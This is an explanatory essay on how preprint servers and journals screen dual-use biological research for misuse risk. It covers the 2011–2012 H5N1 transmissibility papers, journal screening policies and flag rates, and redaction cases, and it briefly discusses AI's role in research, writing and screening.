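# Preprint servers as a checkpoint for AI-assisted hazardous research

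## How hazardous findings become public

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review, in which outside experts assess it for a journal or conference. Preprint servers are websites that host these papers, such as bioRxiv for biology, medRxiv for medicine, and arXiv, which began in physics and now also covers mathematics, computer science and some biology. Many servers screen submissions before posting them, though arXiv calls its own process moderation. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before an article went public. Some servers check for findings that could be used to cause harm, especially in biology. AI complicates that check because it can help produce the findings, write the papers and screen them.

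### The terms

Biosafety measures, such as a sealed cabinet that keeps a technician from breathing in a sample, protect against accidents. Biosecurity measures, such as a lock on the freezer and a log of who opened it, protect against deliberate misuse. A United States Government (2024) oversight policy, replaced in July 2026, extended biosecurity to information and technology as well as pathogens and toxins. Under that definition, a manuscript can be a biosecurity matter.

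Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. For example, a team trying to improve a vaccine may have done DURC if it learns how a virus might escape that vaccine. The words "of concern" narrow the category, since almost any biological research could conceivably be misused. Under the 2024 policy, the label applied only if people with the relevant expertise would expect such results with a non-trivial likelihood, which excluded outcomes they thought technically possible but highly unlikely.

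A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is one that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade existing immunity, to the point where it could cause a pandemic. Seasonal flu viruses are not PEPPs, because they come from nature.

An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm, like the combination of a bank's safe printed in the local newspaper. (A wrong combination would be no hazard at all, a point that matters for screening.)

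In silico research, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, is done by computer without laboratory experiments. It involves no pathogens that could escape, so containment rules don't address its risks, but its results can still be an information hazard. The United States Government (2026) left most purely computational research outside the prohibitions in its new policy.

Managed access means publishing a paper while releasing its sensitive data, code or methods only to vetted applicants. Medicine already does this to protect privacy. Smith and Sandbrink give the example of the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from British general practices and vets both applicants and their study plans before granting access.

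### One project, from idea to reuse

Suppose a university group wants to know why a cattle vaccine protects some herds less well than others. At this point only the scientists can stop the project or change it, and changing it takes little more than redrafting the plan. If the obvious method looked risky, they could choose another that offered the same benefit. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, which presents a web-based tool for assessing one's own research, recommends a check when a group applies for a grant, and again after an important change of plan, after an unforeseen result and before publication.

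The group then applies for money. A funder can refuse, ask for a different experiment, or attach conditions that bind the group for the length of the grant. The university gets involved at about the same time, and its review alternates with the funder's. Under rules the United States Government issued in 2024, the lead scientist flagged a potentially risky proposal. A university committee then weighed its risks and benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks, and the experiments could not start until the funding agency approved that plan. The plan had to cover how the group would do the work and communicate its results, so a decision about publication could come before the group had any results.

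Other university committees also oversee research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from the main US funder of biomedical research, names three pillars of institutional oversight: biosafety committees, boards that review research on people, and committees on the care of laboratory animals. Their members may not know much about misuse. Zhang (*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, 2026) wants these committees to take on dual-use questions formally, but adds that they need specific expertise and guidance.

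Experiments can produce hazardous findings that nobody set out to make. Suppose a group learns why a vaccine fails, and the explanation also shows how the virus escapes it. The lead scientist can halt the work and report the result, as the US policies of 2024 and 2026 both required for research in their most serious categories. The university can suspend the project, and the funder can withdraw its money.

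The decision returns to the scientists when they write the manuscript and choose how much detail to include. Their university may ask to read it first, as Zhang recommends for manuscripts that describe high-consequence methods or data. If they submit it to a preprint server, the server's screeners can post it, decline it, or hold it while they seek advice. The screeners may well be the first people outside the project to see the finished paper.

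Researchers often submit a manuscript to a journal around the time they post it as a preprint. The editors can reject it, ask for cuts, or consult a security specialist alongside the scientific reviewers. But if the preprint is already public, their decision applies only to the journal's version.

The last stage is reuse, when other groups repeat the study, look for mistakes and build on it. If the authors deposited their data under managed access, the people who run the repository can still refuse an applicant, but no one can restrict who reads the paper itself.

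### Why publication is a late checkpoint

By the time a screener opens the file, the scientists already know the findings, and colleagues may have read drafts or heard a talk. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on the US dual-use policy of 2012, gives two practical reasons for moving checks earlier, to the proposal stage: journal editors may not be able to judge a study's biosecurity risks, and once a manuscript exists, it is close to impossible to control where it goes.

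Nobody can control a preprint's spread once it is posted, because readers download it and other websites copy it. Those copies remain even if the server later withdraws the paper. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021), Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues describe preprint publishing as the loss of a safeguard, since nobody can redact an information hazard once it is on a public server. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the use of preprints surged, they concluded that scientists who post research with dual-use implications must do more of the reviewing themselves and consult experts and authorities before they post.

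Screening at this stage is still useful because the earlier checks have gaps. Smith and Sandbrink favour assessing risk when a project is conceived, but they concede that the biology of most concern tends to be exploratory, with aims and methods that can't be specified in advance. Many projects also face no meaningful early check. According to the Global Health Security Index, which Musunuri and colleagues cite, only 1% of countries had adequate review processes for research with especially dangerous pathogens. For a paper from one of the other countries, the server's screener may be the only checkpoint.

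A late checkpoint can still delay publication, which gives authors, editors and officials time to agree on what should appear. Editors can also redact. In 2014 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* removed key details from two manuscripts about a newly found toxin, after its editors had consulted the authors and several US government agencies. Such redaction seems to be unusual. In the four other controversies that Musunuri and colleagues list, the editors and their advisers eventually decided in favour of publication.

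Limiting access to sensitive material is less drastic than cutting it. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that peer reviewers could see it during review, and that later access could depend on the perceived risk. If authors cannot share the real data, they could release a less risky subset or a simulated dataset so outsiders can at least test the analysis.

A screener can also alert someone with more authority, such as the authors' university, their funder or a government agency. This may be useful because a server can only withhold a document, whereas a university can secure the samples and stop the follow-up experiments, even if the paper is already public.

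### The case for openness and the case for restraint

For most of biology, the case for openness is clear. Smith and Sandbrink, who write about the risks of openness, expect that more of it would usually improve defences against biological threats, because it makes science faster and more reliable. During COVID-19, Chinese researchers rapidly shared the genome of the virus, and Musunuri and colleagues consider such sharing a cornerstone of the advances that followed. Manufacturers adjusted vaccine formulations in response to published findings on new variants. A security review that delayed each of those steps by some weeks would have led to more illness, though nobody could have said how much.

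Openness also exposes mistakes, because outsiders who have a study's data and code can check whether its results hold. A redacted study is harder to check. Smith and Sandbrink add that researchers with badly documented or fabricated data might invent a security concern to keep others from examining it. Managed access also has problems, because somebody has to decide who is trustworthy. Judging by an institution's track record would put good scientists at little-known universities at a disadvantage.

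The argument for restraint concerns a small subset of findings. Much of the public's protection against misuse comes from the work being hard and requiring practical skill that papers do not usually convey. Sufficiently detailed instructions reduce that protection. An emergency may justify publishing something quickly, but the paper remains available to anyone after the emergency ends. One precedent for restraint is a US law of 1946, which restricted all information on nuclear weapons until officials declassified it. The parallel is limited because nuclear weapons research has a single obvious purpose and is done mostly within government, while the biology in question is mixed in with work on vaccines and cancer at ordinary universities.

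Some critics object to restricting the research itself, not only its publication. When the US government issued its 2026 policy, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down broadly defined categories of work would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer preferred spending on safer facilities and training. This argument is stronger against stopping a project early than against leaving one sensitive passage out of a finished paper, an advantage of late checks that their critics tend to miss.

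In practice, people disagree about whether withholding a particular paper would prevent anything. That depends on how much is already public, how soon another group would find the same thing, and whether reviewers can recognise a hazardous paper. There is little evidence on any of these questions. Musunuri and colleagues say it is uncertain whether any kind of peer review reliably identifies dual-use risks, and that many of the assumptions behind current oversight are untested.

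### Three uses of AI and two kinds of screening

AI can enter this process at three points, which raise different problems. Researchers can use it to do the research, for instance to predict what a protein will do before anyone makes it. They can write the paper with a large language model (LLM), a text-trained AI system that can write, summarise and classify documents. Preprint servers can also use an LLM to screen submissions.

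AI can be used in the research, in writing the paper, or in screening it, and none of these uses implies the others. A scientist may write up an AI-designed molecule without AI help, or use an LLM to draft a paper about a conventional experiment. AI in the research can change what can be discovered and by whom. Smith and Sandbrink warned in 2022 that openly shared computational methods might reduce the need for laboratory expertise and equipment. AI in the writing mostly changes how many papers are submitted and how polished they look, which burdens screeners even if none of the papers is dangerous. AI in the screening changes who or what reads the papers first.

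Screening covers two jobs. Quality screening checks whether a submission is real research that is complete, original, and sound enough to be worth reading. Hazard screening considers what someone could do with the findings if they are true. A careful, well-documented study can be hazardous, while a worthless one is usually harmless because its findings would not work in practice. The two jobs can conflict, since a reviewer concerned with quality will often ask for a fuller account of the methods, and a reviewer concerned with misuse may want a shorter one. Debate about preprints has mostly been about quality, and Musunuri and colleagues found in 2021 that dual-use concerns had received little attention.

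Hazard screening is also difficult because papers of concern are rare. A screen's sensitivity is the share of papers of concern that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged papers that are of concern. Suppose a server receives 10,000 papers, ten of which are of concern. A screen that catches nine of the ten has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also flags just 1% of the harmless papers, that adds about 100 false alarms, so somebody has to read about 109 papers to find the nine of concern, a precision of about 8%.

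## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known attempt to stop hazardous findings at publication concerned two studies of H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. The true rate may be lower, since mild cases tend to go uncounted. In 2011 two groups reported that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. NIH had funded both.

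Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's group submitted its paper to *Nature*, both in October 2011, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012). A US advisory board first requested cuts to both papers but later changed its mind, and the Dutch government claimed the power to block Fouchier's paper. The journals then published both papers in 2012 without the cuts.

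### The board asks for cuts

The US government had set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to advise it on research that someone could misuse. Its members were outside experts who, unlike most scientists, held security clearances. US officials asked the board to review the two manuscripts. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board could make recommendations but had no legal authority over publication.

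The board told *Science* verbally on 30 November that it wanted details removed, and sent its written recommendation a day later, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The board wanted both papers to report their main conclusion but omit the details needed to repeat the work. *One Study, Two Paths* puts the vote at 23 to none. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the recommendation to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. NIH made the recommendation public on 20 December.

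The board's members explained their advice in a January 2012 statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm of full publication to be unusually large and greater than the benefit. They thought the general finding would alert the world to the need to prepare, while the details could help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

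Paul Keim, who chaired the board, told CIDRAP News that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). He wanted time for a wider discussion and a head start for vaccines and drugs.

Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response to the recommendation would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the omitted material to responsible scientists who asked for it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, considered it essential that flu researchers have the full details. Fouchier's group disagreed with the recommendation but "grudgingly agreed" to it, in the words of one member, and sent *Science* a revised version within about two weeks. The journals then planned to print partial versions in March 2012. Everyone had accepted redaction on the assumption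 that someone would set up a way to share the omitted material.

### Geneva disagrees

The World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Some had been directly involved in the research or its oversight, and others came from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security and agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers.

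The participants argued that the findings could help public health laboratories notice dangerous changes in the virus early, and might help with vaccines. But those laboratories were spread across many countries, and the participants saw no practical way to supply them all while keeping the material confidential. Some also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the removed details, so redaction would inconvenience health workers without doing much to stop a capable adversary.

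The group preferred full publication, but only after a public explanation of why the studies mattered and a review of the safety conditions for further work. It left open the possibility that some future paper would need restricted access. Several participants had a stake in the research, so their preference for publication is weaker evidence than a neutral panel's would have been. Their practical objection is better supported, because the US government was running into the same problem.

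Alberts backed the Geneva outcome. "The supreme court of decision-making on these things should not be me," he said, according to *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012). The journals postponed publication past the planned March date.

### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March, after both groups had revised their manuscripts. The members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and heard a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

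The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They believed neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly than early accounts suggested. The field data had also persuaded them that the findings would be more useful for surveillance than they had supposed. And they worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information, which could damage the cooperation that flu preparedness depends on.

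The six dissenters concluded that the Fouchier manuscript would be directly useful to someone planning harm. They also doubted its benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the changes seen in the laboratory could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Even the majority said that Fouchier's paper should omit information enabling a virus both lethal and airborne, and they joined the dissenters in asking the government to create a controlled-access system for future cases. In its later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the NSABB acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

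It is unclear how much the vote changed because of the new evidence and how much because the board had run out of alternatives. Board member Ken Berns said afterwards that the government had found no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency willing to take on the job. Another member, Michael Imperiale, gave a similar account in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), saying officials had told the board that it could not share the details with some people and not others. That left the board to choose between full publication and none. The board's own report is more guarded, describing a mechanism that officials had not yet identified but were still exploring.

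One dissenter thought the organisers had tilted the meeting. Michael Osterholm, who heads an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter of 12 April that the invited experts were mostly flu researchers with an interest in the outcome, and that the security briefing was nearly useless. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reported the leaked letter. NIH's Amy Patterson denied the charge. Her reply, as summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), was that many members had found the briefing thorough and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he could have. (Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News.)

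With redaction no longer an option, six members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper but in favor of publishing Kawaoka's. They were evidently judging the contents of each manuscript and had not just given up. The 12 votes for Fouchier's paper are more ambiguous, because some of those members might have chosen redaction if it had been available.

NIH's director and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

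### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government. European Union rules require a licence to export certain knowledge that could contribute to weapons, with an exemption for basic research. Dutch ministers held that detailed information about the virus could not leave the EU without a licence. Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, thought the government could prevent publication by refusing to grant one, according to a newspaper report cited in CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

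Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright but had no legal means to do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Export licensing was a makeshift, but it at least let the government examine the risks before the manuscript left the country. Timing mattered because, as Fouchier explained, *Science* would have a constitutional right in the United States to publish the revised paper once it had formally received it.

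Fouchier considered his work basic research and therefore exempt. In mid-April he announced that he would submit the paper without an export licence, as CIDRAP News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied for the licence, and the government granted it on 27 April. *Science* published the paper on 22 June, according to the timeline compiled by the National Academies.

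Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in July 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed by Arms Control Law, said the common opinion was that scientists still had to ask for a licence. He added that publishing in a Dutch journal might formally require no licence, even though readers abroad could see the article within minutes.

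### Why redaction failed

The government had promised legitimate researchers access without having a way to provide it. Someone had to decide who qualified, keep the material secure in dozens of institutions, and accept liability for a leak. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland said that he and his collaborators had seen this need about five years earlier, studied a similar scenario, and told the board about it, to no effect. Keim said that working out the distribution was "not our job". In December NIH said the government was working on a mechanism, but it still had none at the end of March.

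US law made the task harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could only leave basic research open or classify it, unless export controls applied. Classifying the work was impractical because both groups had done it in unclassified laboratories. Classification would not have been a general solution either, since the United States cannot classify other countries' research.

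Export controls exempt basic research only while scientists share their results freely. When the two groups agreed to withhold details, they lost the exemption, and the US and Dutch controls took effect. The organisers of the board's March meeting had to obtain licences from both governments before foreign experts could read the manuscripts there, and the readers had to hand back their paper copies. The decision to redact therefore made it legally harder to give the details to the people for whom the government was supposed to be building an access system.

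Fouchier had also presented his results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011 and discussed them with journalists. Redaction could no longer keep the main finding secret, but the board had only wanted to withhold the details, and van der Bruggen says that Fouchier later stopped discussing the disputed parts. The talk therefore weakened the case for redaction without destroying it. It did more harm to the chances of a calm review, because officials and the public first heard of the work through alarming accounts that nobody could check against a published paper.

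No single authority controlled the publication of both papers. The American board could only advise, an American journal was free to publish, and the Dutch government could threaten a scientist in Rotterdam with prison but had no power over one in Wisconsin. The papers came out seven weeks apart. The licence explains only part of that gap, since *Science* also wanted further peer review and editing.

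### Whether the journals were a brake, and whether it came too late

One lesson people have drawn from the affair is that journals can slow the release of hazardous findings. The journals delayed these findings for a time. About seven months passed between submission and the first publication, and the authors used some of that time to correct misunderstandings about how dangerous their viruses were. The board's members also credited the journals, their peer reviewers and the US government with spotting the problem before publication.

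But the journals never stopped either paper, and showed little sign of wanting to. Their editors waited voluntarily, attached a condition that the government could not meet, and looked for someone else to make the decision. It isn't clear that the delay achieved what Keim had hoped for, since a few months is a short head start in vaccine development. Fouchier's talk in Malta had also caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States, which helped in this case but won't happen with most manuscripts.

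The other lesson, which the board itself drew in March, is that review at the publication stage comes too late. By the time the board saw these papers, the viruses already existed and a conference audience had heard the results.

Fouchier's project complicates that lesson because it had already been through earlier checks. Van der Bruggen recalls that Fouchier applied to NIH four or five years before the Malta talk, that his laboratory raised its containment standard for the work, and that he had to satisfy both Dutch and American rules. Nobody accused him of breaking any, and he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. The checks dealt mainly with containment and left open what the group could publish if the experiments succeeded. According to van der Bruggen, the researchers were surprised when they did. An earlier review would have helped only if reviewers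 had considered publication as well as containment, and had done so again once the results were in.

Two measures followed while the dispute continued. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, which they extended until January 2013. On 29 March the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for dual-use risk, beginning at the proposal stage. Epstein notes that this policy would have covered both H5N1 studies if it had existed when the groups proposed them.

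### If the papers had been preprints

Neither group posted a preprint, and bioRxiv did not open until 2013, so the effect of posting one can only be inferred. If both groups had posted their full manuscripts on the day they submitted them in October 2011, the full text would have been public for weeks by the time the board reached its first decision at the end of November. Cutting details from the journals' versions would then not have kept anything secret or bought the time Keim wanted.

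The Dutch government would have lost most of its leverage too. It might have treated the upload as an unlicensed export and prosecuted Fouchier, but only after the paper was public. But public health laboratories could have used the findings about seven months sooner, without an access system. Other flu specialists could also have seen for themselves that the viruses were less deadly than the news from Malta implied, which might have shortened the alarm.

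The board eventually favoured publication, but only of the revised manuscripts. A preprint would have been the original version, which every member had thought too dangerous to publish in full. The board's later decision therefore does not show that a preprint would have done no harm.

Only a server's screener could have prevented that, and the judgement would have been very hard. The board had security clearances, classified briefings and direct access to the authors, and it still split 12 to 6 over one of the papers. No screener could have matched that review, but holding the papers and alerting NIH would have been enough to keep open the same options that the journals did. The publicity from Malta would have made the need to hold these two manuscripts fairly obvious. A comparable paper that nobody had announced in advance would have been much harder to recognise.

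## How journals screen manuscripts for misuse

In more than a decade up to July 2016, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to consider limits on only six manuscripts, including the two H5N1 papers. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, gave this figure in a statement to a National Academies committee. Journal editors handle almost every other case themselves, with whatever help they choose to seek.

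### The editors' statement of 2003

Journals began to organise their screening for misuse in February 2003, when 32 editors, most of them based in the United States, released a joint statement at a conference in Denver. The anthrax attacks of 2001 had drawn attention to published biology. Earlier in 2001, the *Journal of Virology*, which belongs to the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), had published a study of mousepox, a virus harmless to people, and security specialists worried about what the result implied for smallpox. *One Study, Two Paths* points out that neither the authors nor the editors had access to the classified information on smallpox that might have helped them judge the risk.

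The editors began from the principle that a paper must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. According to the summary in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, they also accepted that concern about misuse was legitimate and asked journals to set up a way of reviewing manuscripts that raised this concern. They said editors should change or refuse a paper if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, Park's report from Denver, says that Ron Atlas, then ASM's president, urged every journal to adopt the guidelines because no country could do the job alone.

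The statement was voluntary, and some of the people who signed it said they worried that security restrictions would hold science back. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes a common argument of the time that scientists should act before others imposed harsher controls on them. He also notes that the review schemes of those years set out procedures but did not explain how to weigh future harms against future benefits. Editors still have to make that judgment case by case.

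### A manuscript's route through a journal

Authors usually get the first chance to raise a concern. In its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern* (DURC), Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, asks authors to disclose whether any regulations treat their study as possible DURC. If it is DURC, they should name the authority that approved it and give the reference number. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) also ask authors to identify their work as possible DURC, according to a meeting report in *Science Editor*.

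Both approaches depend on authors knowing what the term means. Harris told the committee that British researchers held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists on four continents between 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had thought about whether their work could be misused. Springer Nature's question also applies only where regulations exist, and most countries have little regulation of this kind.

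Some journals have tried asking about dual use on a standard form. In 2021 a group of editors and reproducibility specialists published the Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR) checklist, on which life-science authors show where their manuscript reports its materials, methods and approvals. For the item on dual use, authors provide the same approval details that Springer Nature requests. The group tested the checklist at 13 journals, mainly to learn whether authors and editors found it workable. Such an item can record a regulator's earlier decision, but it is unlikely to reveal a hazardous study that nobody has reviewed.

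If authors don't declare a potential for misuse, the journal has to notice it. At the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, software searches each submission for words and phrases of concern, and people also assess it against a set of questions, according to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023). ASM's *Editor Checklist* (2022) includes eight yes-or-no questions on biosafety and biosecurity, alongside items on conflicts of interest, data sharing and grammar. Reviewers have a separate form with boxes that alert the editor when ticked.

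It makes sense for both software and reviewers to check manuscripts. Software can search every manuscript but can't tell a central experiment from a passing mention, while a reviewer can tell the difference but may be concentrating on whether the science is right. ASM's questions are mostly about experiments and what they do to an organism, which suits a microbiology publisher but would be less useful to an editor handling a purely computational paper.

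At the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the editor-in-chief examines any flagged manuscript and can refer it to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Few publishers could copy that step. At an international roundtable in 2008, editors discussed the difficulties of journals with no biosecurity experts to consult or little money for such reviews. ASM nevertheless offered its process as a model for other publishers in a 2023 letter to the White House, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

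A journal without such a committee can consult outsiders. Springer Nature reserves the right to seek expert advice and may order a separate peer review of the dual-use risk alone. *Science* and *PNAS* warn authors that security experts may comment on their work. Each consultation means more people have read the manuscript, so editors have a reason to limit how many experts they consult.

Government officials may also give an opinion, but US editors do not have to follow it. In 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services asked *PNAS* not to publish a paper on protecting the US milk supply. The journal published it anyway, with an editorial arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry ultimately makes people safer.

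The editors then accept the paper, ask for changes or refuse it. They have almost always chosen full publication, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They usually first ask the authors for more detail about their safety and security precautions, and often print an editorial on the scientific value of the work. The published paper may therefore be longer than the one submitted, and the additions tell anyone who repeats the work how to do it safely.

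Journals treat refusal as a last resort. Springer Nature declines a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit, but expects to do so "only very rarely" with papers that are otherwise fit to publish. It may also correct, retract or remove an article after publication.

### How many journals have a policy

Most of the survey evidence is old. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues contacted a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. Twelve of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years.

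More than 60% of the journals did not reply. Editors who had already thought about the subject were probably more likely to answer. If so, the true share with a policy was even lower. The 5.8% is harder to interpret, because editors can only report the dual-use manuscripts they recognised. One respondent had handled some but had never heard the term. Another appeared to believe that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

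Many life-science journals have little need for a dual-use policy. *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking papers for dual-use potential in 2009 and told its authors in 2010. By 2012 it had received no papers of concern, which its science editor thought unsurprising given the journal's subject. A low share of journals with policies would be more worrying in a sample limited to virology and microbiology.

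Resnik also worked on a 2011 survey of 127 editors, who together served about 292 journals. Harris reports that only 11 said their journal had a written policy, and that nine in ten of the journals without one had no plans to write one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts, and about a third agreed that national security might require some form of censorship.

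Hurst and Bobier (2025) found that roughly half of leading life sciences journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of leading AI journals. The life sciences figure is far above Resnik's 7.7%, but the difference doesn't show a trend, because Hurst and Bobier chose highly ranked journals and Resnik's group sampled at random. The gap between the fields is more informative, since researchers who build an AI model for biology may well send the paper to an AI journal.

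Journals often lack statements on research ethics as well as on misuse. *Emerging technologies and research ethics*, which pooled earlier reviews covering 4,440 journals, found that 53.9% had no explicit statement about reporting research ethics. Ethics committees for research on people and animals are far better established than dual-use review, so journals are unlikely to have done more about misuse.

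### How rarely editors flag a paper

Rappert, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, collected the few screening figures that publishers had released. In the years after the 2003 statement, the American Society for Microbiology sent three manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for additional biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of the 74,000 biology papers it received between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason.

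*One Study, Two Paths* describes two exercises in which NIH investigators looked for the same kind of risk in other documents. One team read annual progress summaries that scientists had sent to NIH, and the other read descriptions of projects registered with NIH's own biosafety committee.

| Documents screened | Number | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM manuscripts | 16,000 | 3 | 0.02% |
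| Nature Publishing Group biology manuscripts | 74,000 | 28 | 0.04% |
| NIH progress summaries, 2009 | 3,444 | about 100 | 2.9% |
| NIH biosafety registrations, 2004–2008 | 734 | about 12 | 1.6% |

The NIH teams flagged documents at least 40 times as often as the publishers did. Part of the difference must come from the material, because a biosafety committee mostly sees genetic engineering and work that needs containment, while a biology publisher also receives papers on plant roots and bird migration. The thresholds also differed, since the progress summaries only had to show dual-use potential, while ASM's three manuscripts had already got past whatever informal filter the editors applied. But some of the gap may reflect how hard people were looking, because the NIH teams set out to find dual-use research, whereas an editor checks for it along with everything else.

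Flagging more papers would not necessarily have increased the number of dangerous ones found. The second NIH team examined its dozen or so flagged projects in detail and concluded that nobody could readily use the results of any of them to harm the public.

Rappert finds the low counts remarkable because US spending on biodefence research grew by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of it went to civilian work of the kind that ought to raise concern. He attributes the low counts partly to how reviewers identify risks, describe them and weigh them against benefits, and partly to how little anyone publishes about the outcomes of reviews. Without that information, journals cannot learn from each other's decisions. The same few famous experiments keep coming up in the debate.

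A simpler explanation is that very few papers are dangerous. The director of the NIH institute that distributed much of the biodefence money reportedly said that, in recent decades, NIH had never concluded in hindsight that a project it funded should not have been funded or published. This is only partly reassuring, since NIH was assessing its own record.

The counts can't show what share of hazardous papers a journal catches, because they include only the papers that somebody flagged. To estimate that share, someone would have to check a sample of the unflagged papers for hazards the editors missed. None of the published figures includes such a check.

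ASM's record in later years is similar. Gordon and colleagues reported in 2023 that its journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with accompanying editorials. Two decades without a refusal could mean that the editors are too lenient, that authors agree to changes before editors have to threaten rejection, or that the benefits outweighed the risks each time.

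Refusals elsewhere are nearly as rare. Harris knew of only two manuscripts that editors had rejected because they and the authors could not agree on what to remove. One author published the paper elsewhere. Harris objected that the US guidance on communicating such research was optional, so journals could treat similar papers differently. She also pointed out that everyone in the system has a stake in the decision: scientists want to publish, funders may be reluctant to restrict work they paid for, and editors tend to see restrictions as an attack on sharing results.

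### The botulinum and horsepox decisions

The best-documented redaction involved two *Journal of Infectious Diseases* papers on a botulinum toxin. The researchers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise the toxin, and they themselves raised concerns about releasing its genetic sequence while there was no treatment. *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) explains that the journal waived its usual requirement that authors make such sequences public. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security reasons.

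*Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several cases where an editor persuaded authors to redact or modify details. Changes that an editor and an author agree on privately may leave no public trace, so a count of formal redactions probably understates how often editors intervene.

The botulinum decision was easier than the H5N1 one for several reasons. The authors wanted to withhold the information, so nobody had to overrule them. The sensitive information was a distinct piece of data, so the papers could report the discovery without it. The need to withhold it also seemed likely to be temporary, since a new antitoxin would have removed much of the danger.

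Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. The decision to withhold the sequence was still reasonable on the evidence available at the time. But the case shows a drawback of redaction, because outside laboratories without the sequence could not easily test the claim that had justified withholding it.

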